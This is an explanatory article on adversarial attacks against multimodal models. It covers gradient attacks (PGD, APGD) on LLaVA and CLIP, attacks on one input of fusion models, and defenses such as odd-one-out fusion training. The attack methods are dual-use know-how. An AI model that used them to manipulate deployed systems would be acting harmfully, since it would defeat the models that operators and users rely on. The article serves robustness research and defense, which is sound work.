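# Adversarial robustness in multimodal models: what training on clean data gives, and what must be added

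## Adversarial attacks, multimodal models and clean training

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the model give a wrong answer. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. A multimodal model takes in, or has learned from, more than one kind of data, such as images and text, or camera frames and sound. Each kind is called a modality. Modalities often carry overlapping information about the world, so one might hope that a multimodal model resists an attack on one of them because the others still point to the right answer. Ideally, the model would gain this resistance from clean training, which means training on ordinary data with no attacks in it, without any added defenses.

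Clean training on several modalities has so far given little or no protection against perturbations optimised against the model. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) showed that in models with three inputs, an attack on any one input could outweigh the correct information in the other two. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open language model that also accepts images. The model's captions for ordinary photographs scored 121.3 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. The score fell to 12.86 when each pixel value could change by at most 4 brightness steps out of 255, and to 6.34 at 8 steps. A stronger series of attacks within the same 8-step limit reduced it to 1.63.

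Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) go further in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, arguing that dependencies between modalities make a model more susceptible to attack. They may be right, but showing this requires a comparison with single-modality models, which LLaVA's collapse under attack doesn't provide. Tests like these also require access to the model's weights, so outsiders learn largely from open models, and LLaVA-1.5-7B is a small one.

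### How an attack works

Training a model means adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L$, a number that is large when the output is far from the correct answer $y$. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input $x$ to raise the same loss. If $\delta$ is the change to the input, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

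Here $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the condition under the max keeps every input value within $\varepsilon$ of where it started. With $\varepsilon = 4/255$, an attack can change the red, green and blue values of every pixel at once, each by up to four brightness steps up or down. Budgets for different modalities can't be compared directly. For one task, Yang and colleagues allowed changes of 8/256 on video frames, 0.8 on audio features and one replaced word per sentence of text.

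The formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, such as a particular false caption, and changes the input to lower the loss on that answer.

The loss of a deep network is too irregular to maximise exactly, so attackers approximate. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. It starts from the original input or from a random point inside the budget. The next step is to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for every pixel value whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. Every value then moves by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises it. Any value that has left the permitted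 range goes back to the nearest permitted one, which is the "projection" in the name (written $\Pi$ below). Then the cycle repeats, ten times in some tests and a hundred or more in others:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

With a budget of 4 and a step of 3, a pixel value that starts at 120 goes to 123 if the gradient is positive. If the gradient is positive again, the value goes to 126, and the projection brings it back to 124. If the gradient then turns negative because the rest of the image has changed, the value drops to 121. The attack updates all the other values in the image at the same time, by the same rule.

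To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same small image. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) nevertheless identified weaknesses in PGD. A fixed step size can leave the search stuck on a plateau, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, has a gradient near zero wherever the model is very confident. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it can leave PGD with almost no gradient to follow, so the model looks robust when it isn't.

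Auto-PGD (APGD), their fix for the step size, starts with a step of twice the budget and checks progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, APGD halves the step and resumes from the best point found so far. Malik and colleagues ran APGD for 100 iterations to get the first two attacked scores for LLaVA. For the third, they attacked each image against several reference captions in turn, then repeated the attack at higher numerical precision on the images where it had failed.

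Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute gradients. A transfer attacker lacks these, so they build the perturbation on another model and rely on it also working on the target. An adaptive attacker designs the attack around both the model and its defence, and is the attacker who matters when judging a defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that defeated all thirteen of the defences it examined. These defences came from leading conferences, and the inventors of almost all of them had run their own adaptive tests. Usage of the terms varies. Malik and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has the model's weights and gradients but doesn't know what the user does to the image before feeding it in, which many readers would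 consider much closer to white-box.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Suppose a classifier labels 74 of 100 test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 74%. An attack at $\varepsilon = 4/255$ then finds perturbations that make the classifier mislabel 71 of those 74. The classifier still labels three images correctly, so its robust accuracy is 3%. Both figures count the 26 images it mislabeled from the start as failures.

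The example is realistic. LanguageBind maps several modalities, including images, video and sound, into one shared vector space. In tests reported in *RLBind* (2025), its image accuracy fell from 74.07% to 2.84% under APGD at that budget, and its video accuracy from 42.74% to 0.13%.

Robust accuracy is measured against a specific attack and budget, and it is only an upper bound, because the attack may have missed a harmful perturbation for each of the three surviving images. Croce and Hein combined APGD with two other kinds of attack and ran the ensemble on more than 50 published models. In all but one or two cases, depending on how much computation they spent, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had claimed, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change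 the answer. A bad score under attack is therefore reliable evidence that a multimodal model is vulnerable, but a model with a good score may still fail against a stronger attack within the same budget.

### Three multimodal designs

"Multimodal" covers fairly different designs, and it matters whether a model combines modalities in its training signal or in its input at inference.

A fusion model combines several modalities recording the same event into one prediction. Yang and colleagues write it as $h(g_1(x_1), \ldots, g_k(x_k))$, where each $g_i$ is a network that extracts features from one modality and $h$ merges the features into a prediction. One of their models recognises kitchen actions from video frames, motion and sound. A single-modality attack on it is the maximisation above with $\delta$ added to only one $x_i$, and the drop in performance measures how sensitive the whole model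 is to that input. The modalities jointly describe one event, so if someone tampers with the frames of a person chopping onions, the model still receives the sound of the knife.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each encoder turns its input into a vector. A training batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions gives $N^2$ possible pairings, and the loss rewards high similarity (the cosine of the angle between the vectors) for the $N$ true pairs and low similarity for the rest. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives about a billion pairings per batch.

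To classify an image with CLIP after training, a user encodes the names or short descriptions of the candidate classes and picks the class whose vector is nearest to the image's vector. CLIP therefore pairs each image with its own text only during training. During classification, the class names are the same for every image and contain no information about the particular image being classified. If an attacker shifts the vector of a dog image towards "cat", the text provides no independent evidence that the image shows a dog.

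LLaVA attaches an image encoder to a language model. In the original version, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), CLIP's image encoder turns an image into features, and a trainable matrix (the connecting layer) converts them into vectors of the same size as the ones the language model uses for words. These "visual tokens" join the user's text, and the language model writes its answer from the combined sequence. Training has two stages. In the first, only the connecting layer learns, using captioned images. In the second, the connecting layer and some or all of the language model's parameters learn from instructions paired with example answers. The image encoder keeps its original CLIP weights throughout, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes.

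The training loss is the usual one for language models, $-\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, p)$. It is low when the model gives high probability to each word $y_t$ of the right answer, given the words before it, the image $x$ and the prompt $p$. Malik and colleagues attack the model by changing only $x$ to maximise this loss. They backpropagate gradients through the language model, the connecting layer and the encoder to the pixels.

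LLaVA is trained on images and text together and takes both as input, but the text is usually a question about the image. A question such as "What colour is the bus?" gives the model no independent evidence of the colour, so the prompt can't correct visual tokens that an attack has corrupted.

### Natural changes in data are a separate test

People also use "robust" for something else: a model that keeps its accuracy when the data change in ordinary ways. A classifier that learned from photographs may meet sketches, or familiar objects from odd camera angles. Radford and colleagues, following earlier work, keep such natural shifts, which consist of newly collected images, apart from synthetic ones that someone makes by altering existing images, and they put adversarial attacks in the second group. (One of the natural test sets has the unlucky name ImageNet Adversarial. It holds real photographs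 that classifiers find hard, and nobody has perturbed them.)

A model can do well on sketches and still fail completely under adversarial attack, because accuracy on sketches is an average while robust accuracy measures the worst case for each image. Accuracy on sketches is the share of sketches the model gets right, and nobody chose those sketches using the model's gradients. Robust accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model answers correctly at every point in the permitted region around it.

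Rough arithmetic shows how much more an attack can change a model's output than random noise of the same size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose the model's score for the right class depends linearly on these values, with every weight 0.001 in size. Adding or subtracting 4/255 at random from each value typically moves the score by only about 0.006, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker who matches the direction of every change to the sign of its weight moves the score by about 2.4, nearly four hundred times as far, with a perturbation that is no larger in any pixel. Real networks aren't linear like this, but the gap between random and chosen directions is why good performance under noise or new camera angles is such weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

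### Where the question comes from

CLIP made the distinction pressing because it coped much better with natural shifts than earlier classifiers of similar accuracy. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a survey of large models that others adapt to many tasks, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) had some reason to expect that these models would also resist attacks. Earlier research suggested that robustness to attacks takes far more data and larger networks than ordinary accuracy does, and these models had both. Yet the survey found little gain in worst-case robustness from their unprecedented scale. Bommasani and colleagues left open whether coping with natural shifts might still help against real-world attackers, who often have limited computation or can make only a limited number of queries to the model, but they were fairly hopeful that it would.

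Bommasani and colleagues also described how extra modalities could hurt robustness. CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because someone had stuck a label reading "iPod" on it. The attack required no gradients or perturbation budget, only the knowledge that the model had learned to associate written words with objects. They added that a shared model is a single point of failure for whatever people build on it. LLaVA, which uses CLIP's encoder unchanged, is a fair example.

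Three years later, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) posed explicit research questions on the matter in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. By then, several groups had shown that gradient attacks on multimodal language models were easy and effective through images but slow and unreliable through text, because pixel values, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. Adding images to a language model therefore gives attackers an easier route than text. Anwar and colleagues asked whether anyone can build a robust multimodal model without first solving robustness for each modality separately. The answer would be yes if redundancy between modalities provided the robustness people hope for.

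They also asked how design and training choices affect robustness, and in particular whether models assembled from a ready-made image encoder and a ready-made language model differ from models trained end to end on text and images. They were pessimistic because computer vision had not solved the problem after many years of work, and they saw no clear reason why multimodal language models would do better. LLaVA's results fit that expectation, but LLaVA is an assembled model, so its results don't show whether end-to-end training makes a difference.

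## Why a second source of information might be expected to protect a model

Suppose an attacker alters a self-driving car's camera image so that a model using only that image no longer recognises a truck. The laser depth readings still show a large solid object on the road, so a model that receives both inputs ought to detect the truck.

This expectation rests on four premises:

1. The unattacked inputs contain enough information for the right answer.
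2. Training on clean data makes the model use that information.
3. No single input can outweigh the rest.
4. The attacker can't alter the other inputs.

If any of these conditions is false, the model can fail even if the others hold. Training can influence only whether the model uses the information and how much weight one input can have. The task determines whether the other inputs contain the answer, and the system around the model determines whether an attacker can reach them.

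### What the other inputs contain

A simple way to test for redundancy is to remove one input and train a model on the rest. Yang and colleagues did this for three tasks, to see how well a model would do if the input to ignore were always known. For KITTI, a driving dataset, their full model received camera frames and two depth maps, one from a laser scanner and one computed from a pair of cameras. Its average precision on cars (a detection score out of 100) was 93.5, and a model trained without the camera frames reached 90.4.

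The other two tasks had less redundancy. In kitchen videos, a model with frames, motion and sound named the complete action correctly in 30.2% of clips, compared with 21.9% without the frames. Accuracy fell more for nouns than for verbs, presumably because the sound of chopping doesn't reveal what is being chopped. In film reviews, removing the text lowered accuracy at classifying opinions as positive or negative from about 80% to 70%, where guessing would give 50%. A defence that only ignores the attacked input is unlikely to do better than a model without that input, even if it detects every attack.

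When a model answers questions about images, the second input, the question, may contain no part of the answer. In *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning*, Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2021) took 100 pairs of images and questions and covered by hand the parts of each image that seemed to matter for combining it with the question. These parts made up 7.25% of the image on average, and the model failed on half of the pairs. They treat the fusion mechanism as the weak point. A simpler explanation for at least some of the failures is that hiding the relevant object removes the only evidence, which no way of combining the inputs could restore.

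### Redundancy in training and redundancy in use

A model can also have a second source of information during training but not when someone uses it. CLIP is the clearest case. It trains on images paired with captions, but when it classifies, its only text is a fixed list of class names. Radford and colleagues point out that the text encoder in effect turns these names into the weights of a linear classifier. The user can compute these weights once and apply them to every later image, clean or attacked.

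Adding more text doesn't change this. For ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 object classes, Radford and colleagues wrote 80 different prompts per class, such as "A photo of a big {label}", and averaged the resulting vectors. Accuracy rose by 3.5% over a single prompt, but all 80 prompts still describe the class rather than the particular image.

A model that receives a news photograph with its caption could compare the picture with a description that the attacker may not have touched. Captions might also help during training, by teaching the image encoder features that are harder to disturb. That is a separate hypothesis and needs its own evidence. Redundancy between inputs does not support it, because a model that uses captions only in training has just one input about the scene when it is attacked.

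### When training neglects a modality

A model may not learn to use all its inputs, even when all of them are present and informative. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained networks to recognise 400 human actions in video. A network that received only the frames reached 72.6% accuracy. Adding sound lowered this to 71.4%, and adding both sound and motion to 70.0%. This is odd, because the larger networks could have matched the frames-only network by ignoring the extra inputs.

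Wang and colleagues blame overfitting. The network with sound had nearly twice as many parameters as the one without, and it did better on the training videos but worse on new ones. The network also overfitted to sound sooner than to frames, so no single training schedule suited both. Their method, Gradient-Blending, gives each modality its own classifier as well as the shared one, and weights the training losses by how well each is generalising. This raised accuracy with sound and frames to 75.8%, which shows that the sound contained useful information that ordinary joint training had failed to use.

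Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) offer a different explanation in *Modality Competition*. They prove that in a simplified network, with a one-layer encoder for each of two modalities, gradient descent tends to learn each class from only one modality. Which one it learns from depends partly on chance. Before training, one encoder's random weights happen to match the features of a class slightly better than the other's do. Early in training, each match grows at a rate proportional to the square, or a higher power, of its current strength, so a small lead soon becomes a large one. If two matches start at 0.011 and 0.010 and grow in proportion to their squares, the first reaches 1 when the second has only reached 0.1. By then the encoder with the stronger match is starting to fit the training examples, and the other never catches up.

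The finished network makes no mistakes on its training set, so training accuracy does not reveal the neglect. The theorem guarantees only that the neglected encoder, used on its own, gets at least 1/K of new examples wrong, where K is the number of classes. Huang and colleagues call this almost random guessing, which is an overstatement, because with 100 classes the guaranteed minimum error is 1%, while random guessing is wrong 99% of the time. Their experiment is better evidence. They trained a network to classify items from images and text, then tested its image encoder separately. Accuracy was zero for some classes, including "fabric" and "business", although a network trained on images alone had recognised some of those items.

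If a model has learned a class only from images, intact text or sound won't help it recognize that class when someone attacks the image. It is unclear how common this is in current systems. Both papers study networks that learn all their modalities jointly, and exclude models such as LLaVA, which combine separately pre-trained encoders.

### How one input outweighs two

Now suppose training has gone well and the model uses all three of its modalities. Each modality gives a score that is positive for the right answer and negative for the wrong one. On a clean example, each score is +2. The model averages the scores and chooses its answer by the sign of the average.

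Let the image score be linear in 150,528 pixel values, as in the earlier comparison with random noise, but with a mean absolute weight of 0.03. The best attack moves the score by $\varepsilon$ times the number of values times the mean absolute weight, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). For a single brightness step, that is

$$\frac{1}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times 0.03 \approx 17.7.$$

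The image score falls from +2 to −15.7. The mean of the three scores is then (−15.7 + 2 + 2)/3 = −3.9, so the model gives the wrong answer even though two of its three inputs are intact and correct. The median is still +2, which would give the right answer.

The intact inputs made the attack harder. An attacker has to move the image score by 2 if the model uses that score alone, and by 6 if it uses the mean of all three scores. But this only raises the necessary budget from about 0.11 to 0.34 of a brightness step, still below the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, which is one full step.

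Real networks are more complicated than this example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that they are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significant non-linearity even within small perturbations, and more of it in the direction of an attack than in random directions. The example holds either way, because it only requires that a small change to the image can change its score a lot.

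The median can be wrong on clean data when the mean is right. If only one of three modalities has captured the decisive moment, the scores might be +5, −1 and −1, which give a correct mean of +1 but an incorrect median of −1. With two modalities, there is no majority. If the image gives −15.7 and the sound +2, the median and the mean are both about −6.9. The disagreement suggests that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which input to distrust.

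Averaging probabilities instead of scores also limits the damage. A score of +2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88 for the right answer, and −15.7 to almost zero, so the three average 0.59 and the model is still right. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, compared several combination rules and found that averaging probabilities, known as the sum rule, worked best. They attributed this to its low sensitivity to estimation errors, though attacks are a much harsher test. Yang and colleagues describe their averaging model as a form of soft voting, but for two of their three tasks it averages raw scores, which have no upper or lower limit, instead of probabilities.

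Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, prove a more general version of the trade-off for models that join the features of two modalities and pass them to a linear classifier. An attack on modality 1 can't change the answer unless the size of the perturbation $\delta$, measured as its Euclidean length, is at least

$$\|\delta\|_2 \ge \frac{c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta}{c_1\tau_1}.$$

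Here $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are the margins by which each modality favours the right class over its closest rival, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the weights the classifier gives those margins, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\tau_1$ is the most the first margin can change per unit of perturbation. Evidence from the second modality raises the numerator and so strengthens the guarantee. But if the model gives a large weight to a fragile modality, the denominator is large and the guarantee shrinks towards zero. The bound doesn't cover models that mix the modalities at an earlier stage.

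The experiments on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of videos with sound, help to distinguish whether a model neglects a modality or is influenced too much by it. The table shows accuracy on clean videos, videos with the audio missing, and videos with the audio under a PGD attack.

| Training on clean data | Clean | Audio missing | Audio attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 64.3% | 23.0% | 11.0% |
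| Gradient-Blending | 70.4% | 43.0% | 15.7% |
| Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training | 75.8% | 59.1% | 32.7% |

With ordinary training, the model depends heavily on audio and does badly without it. Gradient-Blending largely corrects this, nearly doubling accuracy without audio, but it raises accuracy under attack by less than five points. The third method, from Yang, Wei and colleagues, enlarges the margin of the weaker modality and then adjusts the weights to raise a guaranteed bound. It does better still, but in every row the model is more accurate with no audio than with attacked audio. So teaching the model to use its other inputs isn't enough, because the attacked input can still outweigh them.

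### Why clean training sets no limit

Clean training doesn't correct this because, on clean data, letting one input outweigh the others is often the right thing to do. Suppose the two possible answers, A and B, are equally common. Suppose also that the modalities are independent given the class, meaning that once you know the class, one input tells you nothing more about another. If $p_i(x_i \mid A)$ is the probability density of input $x_i$ among examples of class A, Bayes' rule gives

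$$\ln\frac{P(A \mid x_1,x_2,x_3)}{P(B \mid x_1,x_2,x_3)} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \ln\frac{p_i(x_i \mid A)}{p_i(x_i \mid B)}.$$

Choosing A whenever this sum is positive is the most accurate rule possible on clean data. Each term is a log-likelihood ratio, which has no maximum size. If the scores in the example are such ratios, a score of +2 means that an input is about 7 times as likely under A as under B, and two such inputs together favour A by about 55 to 1. A score of −15.7 means that the image is over six million times as likely under B as under A. If the image is genuine, the answer is almost certainly B, and the model should choose it. So even a model that learned the clean data perfectly would not limit one input's influence. The size of the perturbation needed to exploit this depends on how steeply the score changes with the input.

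To limit the influence, the rule has to allow for corrupt inputs. Suppose that with probability $\alpha$ an input carries no information about the class. Each class density $p$ then becomes $(1-\alpha)p + \alpha q$, where $q$ is the average of the two class densities. If $r$ is the original likelihood ratio of A to B, the new ratio is

$$r' = \frac{(2-\alpha)\,r + \alpha}{(2-\alpha) + \alpha\, r}.$$

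However close to zero an attacker pushes $r$, the new score $\ln r'$ can't fall below $\ln\left(\alpha/(2-\alpha)\right)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this floor is −2.94. The two intact scores shrink from 2 to 1.68 each, so the total is about +0.4 and the model is right. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the floor is −5.29 and the intact scores are 1.96 each, so the total is about −1.4 and the model is wrong. The sign changes near $\alpha = 0.05$, so the rule has to treat at least about one input in twenty as corrupt for the two intact inputs to outweigh the attacked one.

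The same formula limits the weight of genuine evidence. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a genuine image score of +15.7 counts for only +2.94, and two mistaken scores of −2 would outweigh it. With only two modalities, no shared value of $\alpha$ helps, because the formula never makes the smaller score outweigh the larger one, and −15.7 still outweighs +2. The designer would need a separate $\alpha$ for each modality and would have to know in advance which modality attackers are more likely to target.

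Clean data can't teach the model a suitable $\alpha$ because it contains no attacks. A model could learn from faults in real recordings, such as a muted microphone, that an input is sometimes useless. But the $\alpha$ it learned would reflect how often microphones fail, and an attacker can strike whenever it is advantageous. Faults also look nothing like attacks. Even when Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier with random noise that changed every pixel by the attacker's full budget, it misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise. They note that neural networks can represent functions that resist attack. Ordinary training contains nothing that favours such a function, so the designer has to add something that does.

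### When the attacker can reach the other inputs

A median or a cap on influence protects the model only while most of its inputs are intact. Yang and colleagues think it realistic to assume an attack on one modality at a time, particularly when the physical sensors aren't coupled. That is reasonable for a camera and a laser scanner, but less so for some of the inputs in their own tests. The stereo depth map in the driving task comes from camera images, and systems usually compute motion in a video from its frames. A pattern painted on a truck could therefore disturb the camera frame and the depth map together. The attacker would then control two of the three inputs, and the median would follow them. The experiments perturb each input separately, after any such computation, so the results can't show this problem.

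Sometimes one person supplies every input. Vishwamitra and colleagues mention moderating hateful posts on social media as a use for models that process images and text together. Whoever uploads a hateful meme chooses both the picture and the words on it, so an attacker could have altered everything the moderating model receives. A defense therefore has to protect both the image and the text at once.

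## Attacks on one input of a fusion model, and training it to cross-check

Redundancy should help most when a model has three inputs and an attacker can change only one. Yang and colleagues tested this case on the three tasks described earlier: naming actions in kitchen videos, detecting objects on the road, and judging whether film reviews are positive. They trained models on clean data, then attacked one input at a time, leaving the other two intact.

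The kitchen videos are 39,596 clips from EPIC-Kitchens. The model chooses one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns for each clip, and an action counts as correct only if both are right. For the film reviews, which come from CMU-MOSI, the model receives the reviewer's video, voice and words. The attack on every input except text was PGD with ten steps. It could change the frames and motion in the kitchen videos by up to 8/256, and each of the three inputs in the driving task by up to 16/256. The text attack on the reviews could replace one word per sentence, starting with the words that mattered most to the prediction.

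### Two intact inputs out of three

The standard fusion model joins the features from all three inputs into one vector and passes it to the final layers. On kitchen videos, its accuracy fell from 30.2% to 0.0%, whichever input the attack changed. Its accuracy on verbs alone fell from 59.0% to at most 0.2%, which is worse than picking one of the 126 verbs at random.

In the driving task, an attack on the camera image cut average precision on cars from 93.5 to 14.3. An attack on the stereo depth map cut it to 3.6, and one on the laser depth map cut it to 1.6. Yet the two intact inputs were enough for a score above 90.

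The film reviews show that a tampered input can do much more harm than a missing one. Removing the text lowered accuracy by only about ten points, but replacing one word per sentence lowered it from 79.8% to 39.5%, well below what guessing would achieve. Attacking the voice lowered it to 56.9%, and attacking the video lowered it to 51.2%.

Yang and colleagues also trained a separate model for each input and averaged the outputs, but this was no safer, as the earlier example with averaged scores suggests. Accuracy on kitchen actions again fell to 0.0% under every attack, and precision on cars fell from 93.6 to between 3.1 and 12.6.

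The attacker doesn't need to know how the model combines its inputs. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on a single input, using the fusion model's own feature extractor, and computed a perturbation against this classifier. When they gave the fusion model the perturbed input along with two clean inputs, its accuracy on kitchen actions was at most 0.4%. They find this alarming, although their attacker still had the exact feature extractor. This is realistic for systems built on a public encoder, but less so for others.

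Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, ran a similar test with two inputs. Their model recognises events, such as someone playing the cello, from a video frame and its sound. On a set of music videos it was right 88.5% of the time. A PGD attack on the sound reduced accuracy to 13.5%, while a model trained on frames alone reached 81.7%, so a designer who expected such attacks would have done better to leave the sound out. An attack on the frames reduced accuracy to 1.9%, while a model trained on sound alone reached 59.6%.

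Fusion looks better when compared with a model that has only the attacked input. Tian and Xu also used FGSM, a weaker, one-step attack. When the frames were attacked, the frames-only model's accuracy was 11.5% and the fusion model's was 45.2%. When the sound was attacked, the sound-only model's accuracy was zero and the fusion model's was 51.9%. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) likewise found fusion detectors more robust than detectors with only a camera or only a laser scanner. The intact input therefore helps against weak attacks, but most of this help disappears when the attack is stronger. In Tian and Xu's comparison of methods, switching from FGSM to PGD lowered the fusion model's accuracy from 50.0% to 13.5% for attacks on sound, and from 25.0% to 1.9% for attacks on frames.

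### Random noise on one input

Kim and Ghosh (2019) had earlier studied the effect of random noise in one input, in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*. They used a linear model to show why training on clean data doesn't determine how a model will respond to such noise.

Suppose a camera measures two quantities, $z_1$ and $z_3$, and a laser scanner measures $z_2$ and $z_3$. The redundant part is $z_3$, which both sensors record. Let the right answer be

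$$y = z_1 + 5z_2 + 10z_3.$$

A linear model gives weight $g_1$ to the camera's copy of $z_3$ and weight $g_2$ to the laser's copy. On clean data the copies are identical, so the model makes no errors as long as $g_1 + g_2 = 10$. Clean accuracy is the same whether the weights are 1 and 9 or 5 and 5.

The splits differ in how well they handle noise. If every value from one sensor has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error is $\sigma^2(1 + g_1^2)$ for a noisy camera and $\sigma^2(25 + g_2^2)$ for a noisy laser. A split of 1 and 9 gives errors of $2\sigma^2$ and $106\sigma^2$, so a noisy camera barely affects the model but a noisy laser makes it fail. An even split gives $26\sigma^2$ and $50\sigma^2$. The split with the smallest worst case is 6.2 and 3.8, which gives $39.4\sigma^2$ for either sensor. A linear model can't improve on this because its weights are fixed,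 so it can't drop a sensor that becomes noisy.

To make a network choose a good split, Kim and Ghosh train it on the worst single-input fault:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaxSSN}} = \max_i L\big(y, f(x_1, \ldots, x_i + \epsilon_i, \ldots, x_k)\big).$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is random noise on input $i$. Training alternates between clean and noisy steps. In a noisy step, the method adds noise to each input in turn, then updates the network on the case with the highest loss.

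One test used AVOD, a detector that combines camera images with laser readings. The image noise was very heavy, with a standard deviation of 191 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. When noise was added to one sensor at a time, AVOD's score for locating cars in three dimensions, at medium difficulty, fell from 72.7 to 41.8 in the worse of the two cases. After training on single-input noise, the score was 62.1 under noise and 67.1 on clean data. Training with noise on both inputs at once helped less, giving 52.7 under noise. So the faults used in training need to resemble the faults the designer expects, including whether they affect one input or both at once.

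Kim and Ghosh made AVOD more robust to noise by changing its fusion layer, without training on noisy data. AVOD normally averages each camera feature with the laser feature in the same position, although the two may represent different things. Their replacement layer learns which features to mix, under a penalty that keeps most of its weights near zero. The score under noise rose from 41.8 to 54.0, and the clean score fell to 67.7.

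Redundancy does protect against random sensor noise. *DeepFusion* (2022), which describes another camera and laser detector, also reports that fusion models tolerate such noise much better than a laser-only model. But AVOD kept more than half its score under noise that left images almost unrecognisable, while attacks of 16 brightness steps left Yang and colleagues' detector with a score of at most 14.3. The detectors and scores aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast fits the earlier point that tolerance of faults is a poor guide to robustness against attacks.

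### Training a model to find the input that doesn't fit

Yang and colleagues propose a repair that lets the model change its weights from one example to the next. They freeze the clean-trained model's feature extractors and replace the part that combines the features.

The new part begins with an "odd-one-out" network, which receives the features $z$ from all $k$ inputs. It outputs $k+1$ probabilities: $o_0$ that every input is clean, and $o_1$ to $o_k$ that an attacker has changed input 1, input 2 and so on. Alongside it are $k+1$ small fusion networks. The network $e_0$ combines all the inputs, and each $e_i$ combines all except input $i$. The model adds up their outputs, weighted by the probabilities:

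$$z_{\text{output}} = \sum_{i=0}^{k} o_i(z)\, e_i(z).$$

If the odd-one-out network identifies the image as the attacked input with full confidence, the result comes entirely from the fusion network that doesn't receive the image. With less confidence, the attacked image still affects the result. In the earlier example, the attacked image had a score of −15.7 and the other two inputs had +2 each. Suppose for simplicity that each fusion network averages the scores of its inputs. The network without the image then gives +2, and the network with all three inputs gives −3.9. If the odd-one-out network divides all its weight between these two, the model is right only when the image-free network gets more than about 66% of it.

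Training runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean examples. Penalise the odd-one-out network if it gives a low probability to "all clean", and penalise the whole model if it gives wrong answers.
2. Compute an attack on the first input, using gradients through the whole model, including the odd-one-out network.
3. Extract features from the attacked input and combine them with the clean features of the others. Penalise the odd-one-out network if it fails to name the first input, and again penalise wrong answers.
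4. Do the same for every other input.
5. Add up the penalties and update the odd-one-out network and the fusion networks.

If $z^{(0)}$ are the clean features, $z^{(i)}$ the features when the attack is on input $i$, and $f$ the answer the model computes from them, the total loss is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{k}\left[-\log o_i\big(z^{(i)}\big) + L\big(f(z^{(i)}), y\big)\right].$$

The procedure generates new attacks at every step, so the model can't succeed by memorising a fixed set. Yang and colleagues describe it as adversarial training of the fusion part only.

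### How much the repair recovers

The table compares the standard and repaired models under an attack on one input. The next column gives the score of what Yang and colleagues call an oracle, a model trained without the attacked input. The last column shows how often the odd-one-out network correctly identified the attacked input. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for cars, where they are average precision.

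| Task | Attacked input | Standard | Repaired | Oracle | Attack located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | Frames | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 | 73.4% |
| Kitchen actions | Motion | 0.0 | 22.1 | 23.8 | 88.6% |
| Kitchen actions | Sound | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 | 84.7% |
| Cars | Camera | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 | 93.5% |
| Cars | Laser depth | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 | 98.2% |
| Cars | Stereo depth | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 98.0% |
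| Film reviews | Voice | 56.9 | 73.2 | 78.6 | 95.3% |
| Film reviews | Video | 51.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 | 91.2% |
| Film reviews | Text | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 | 86.4% |

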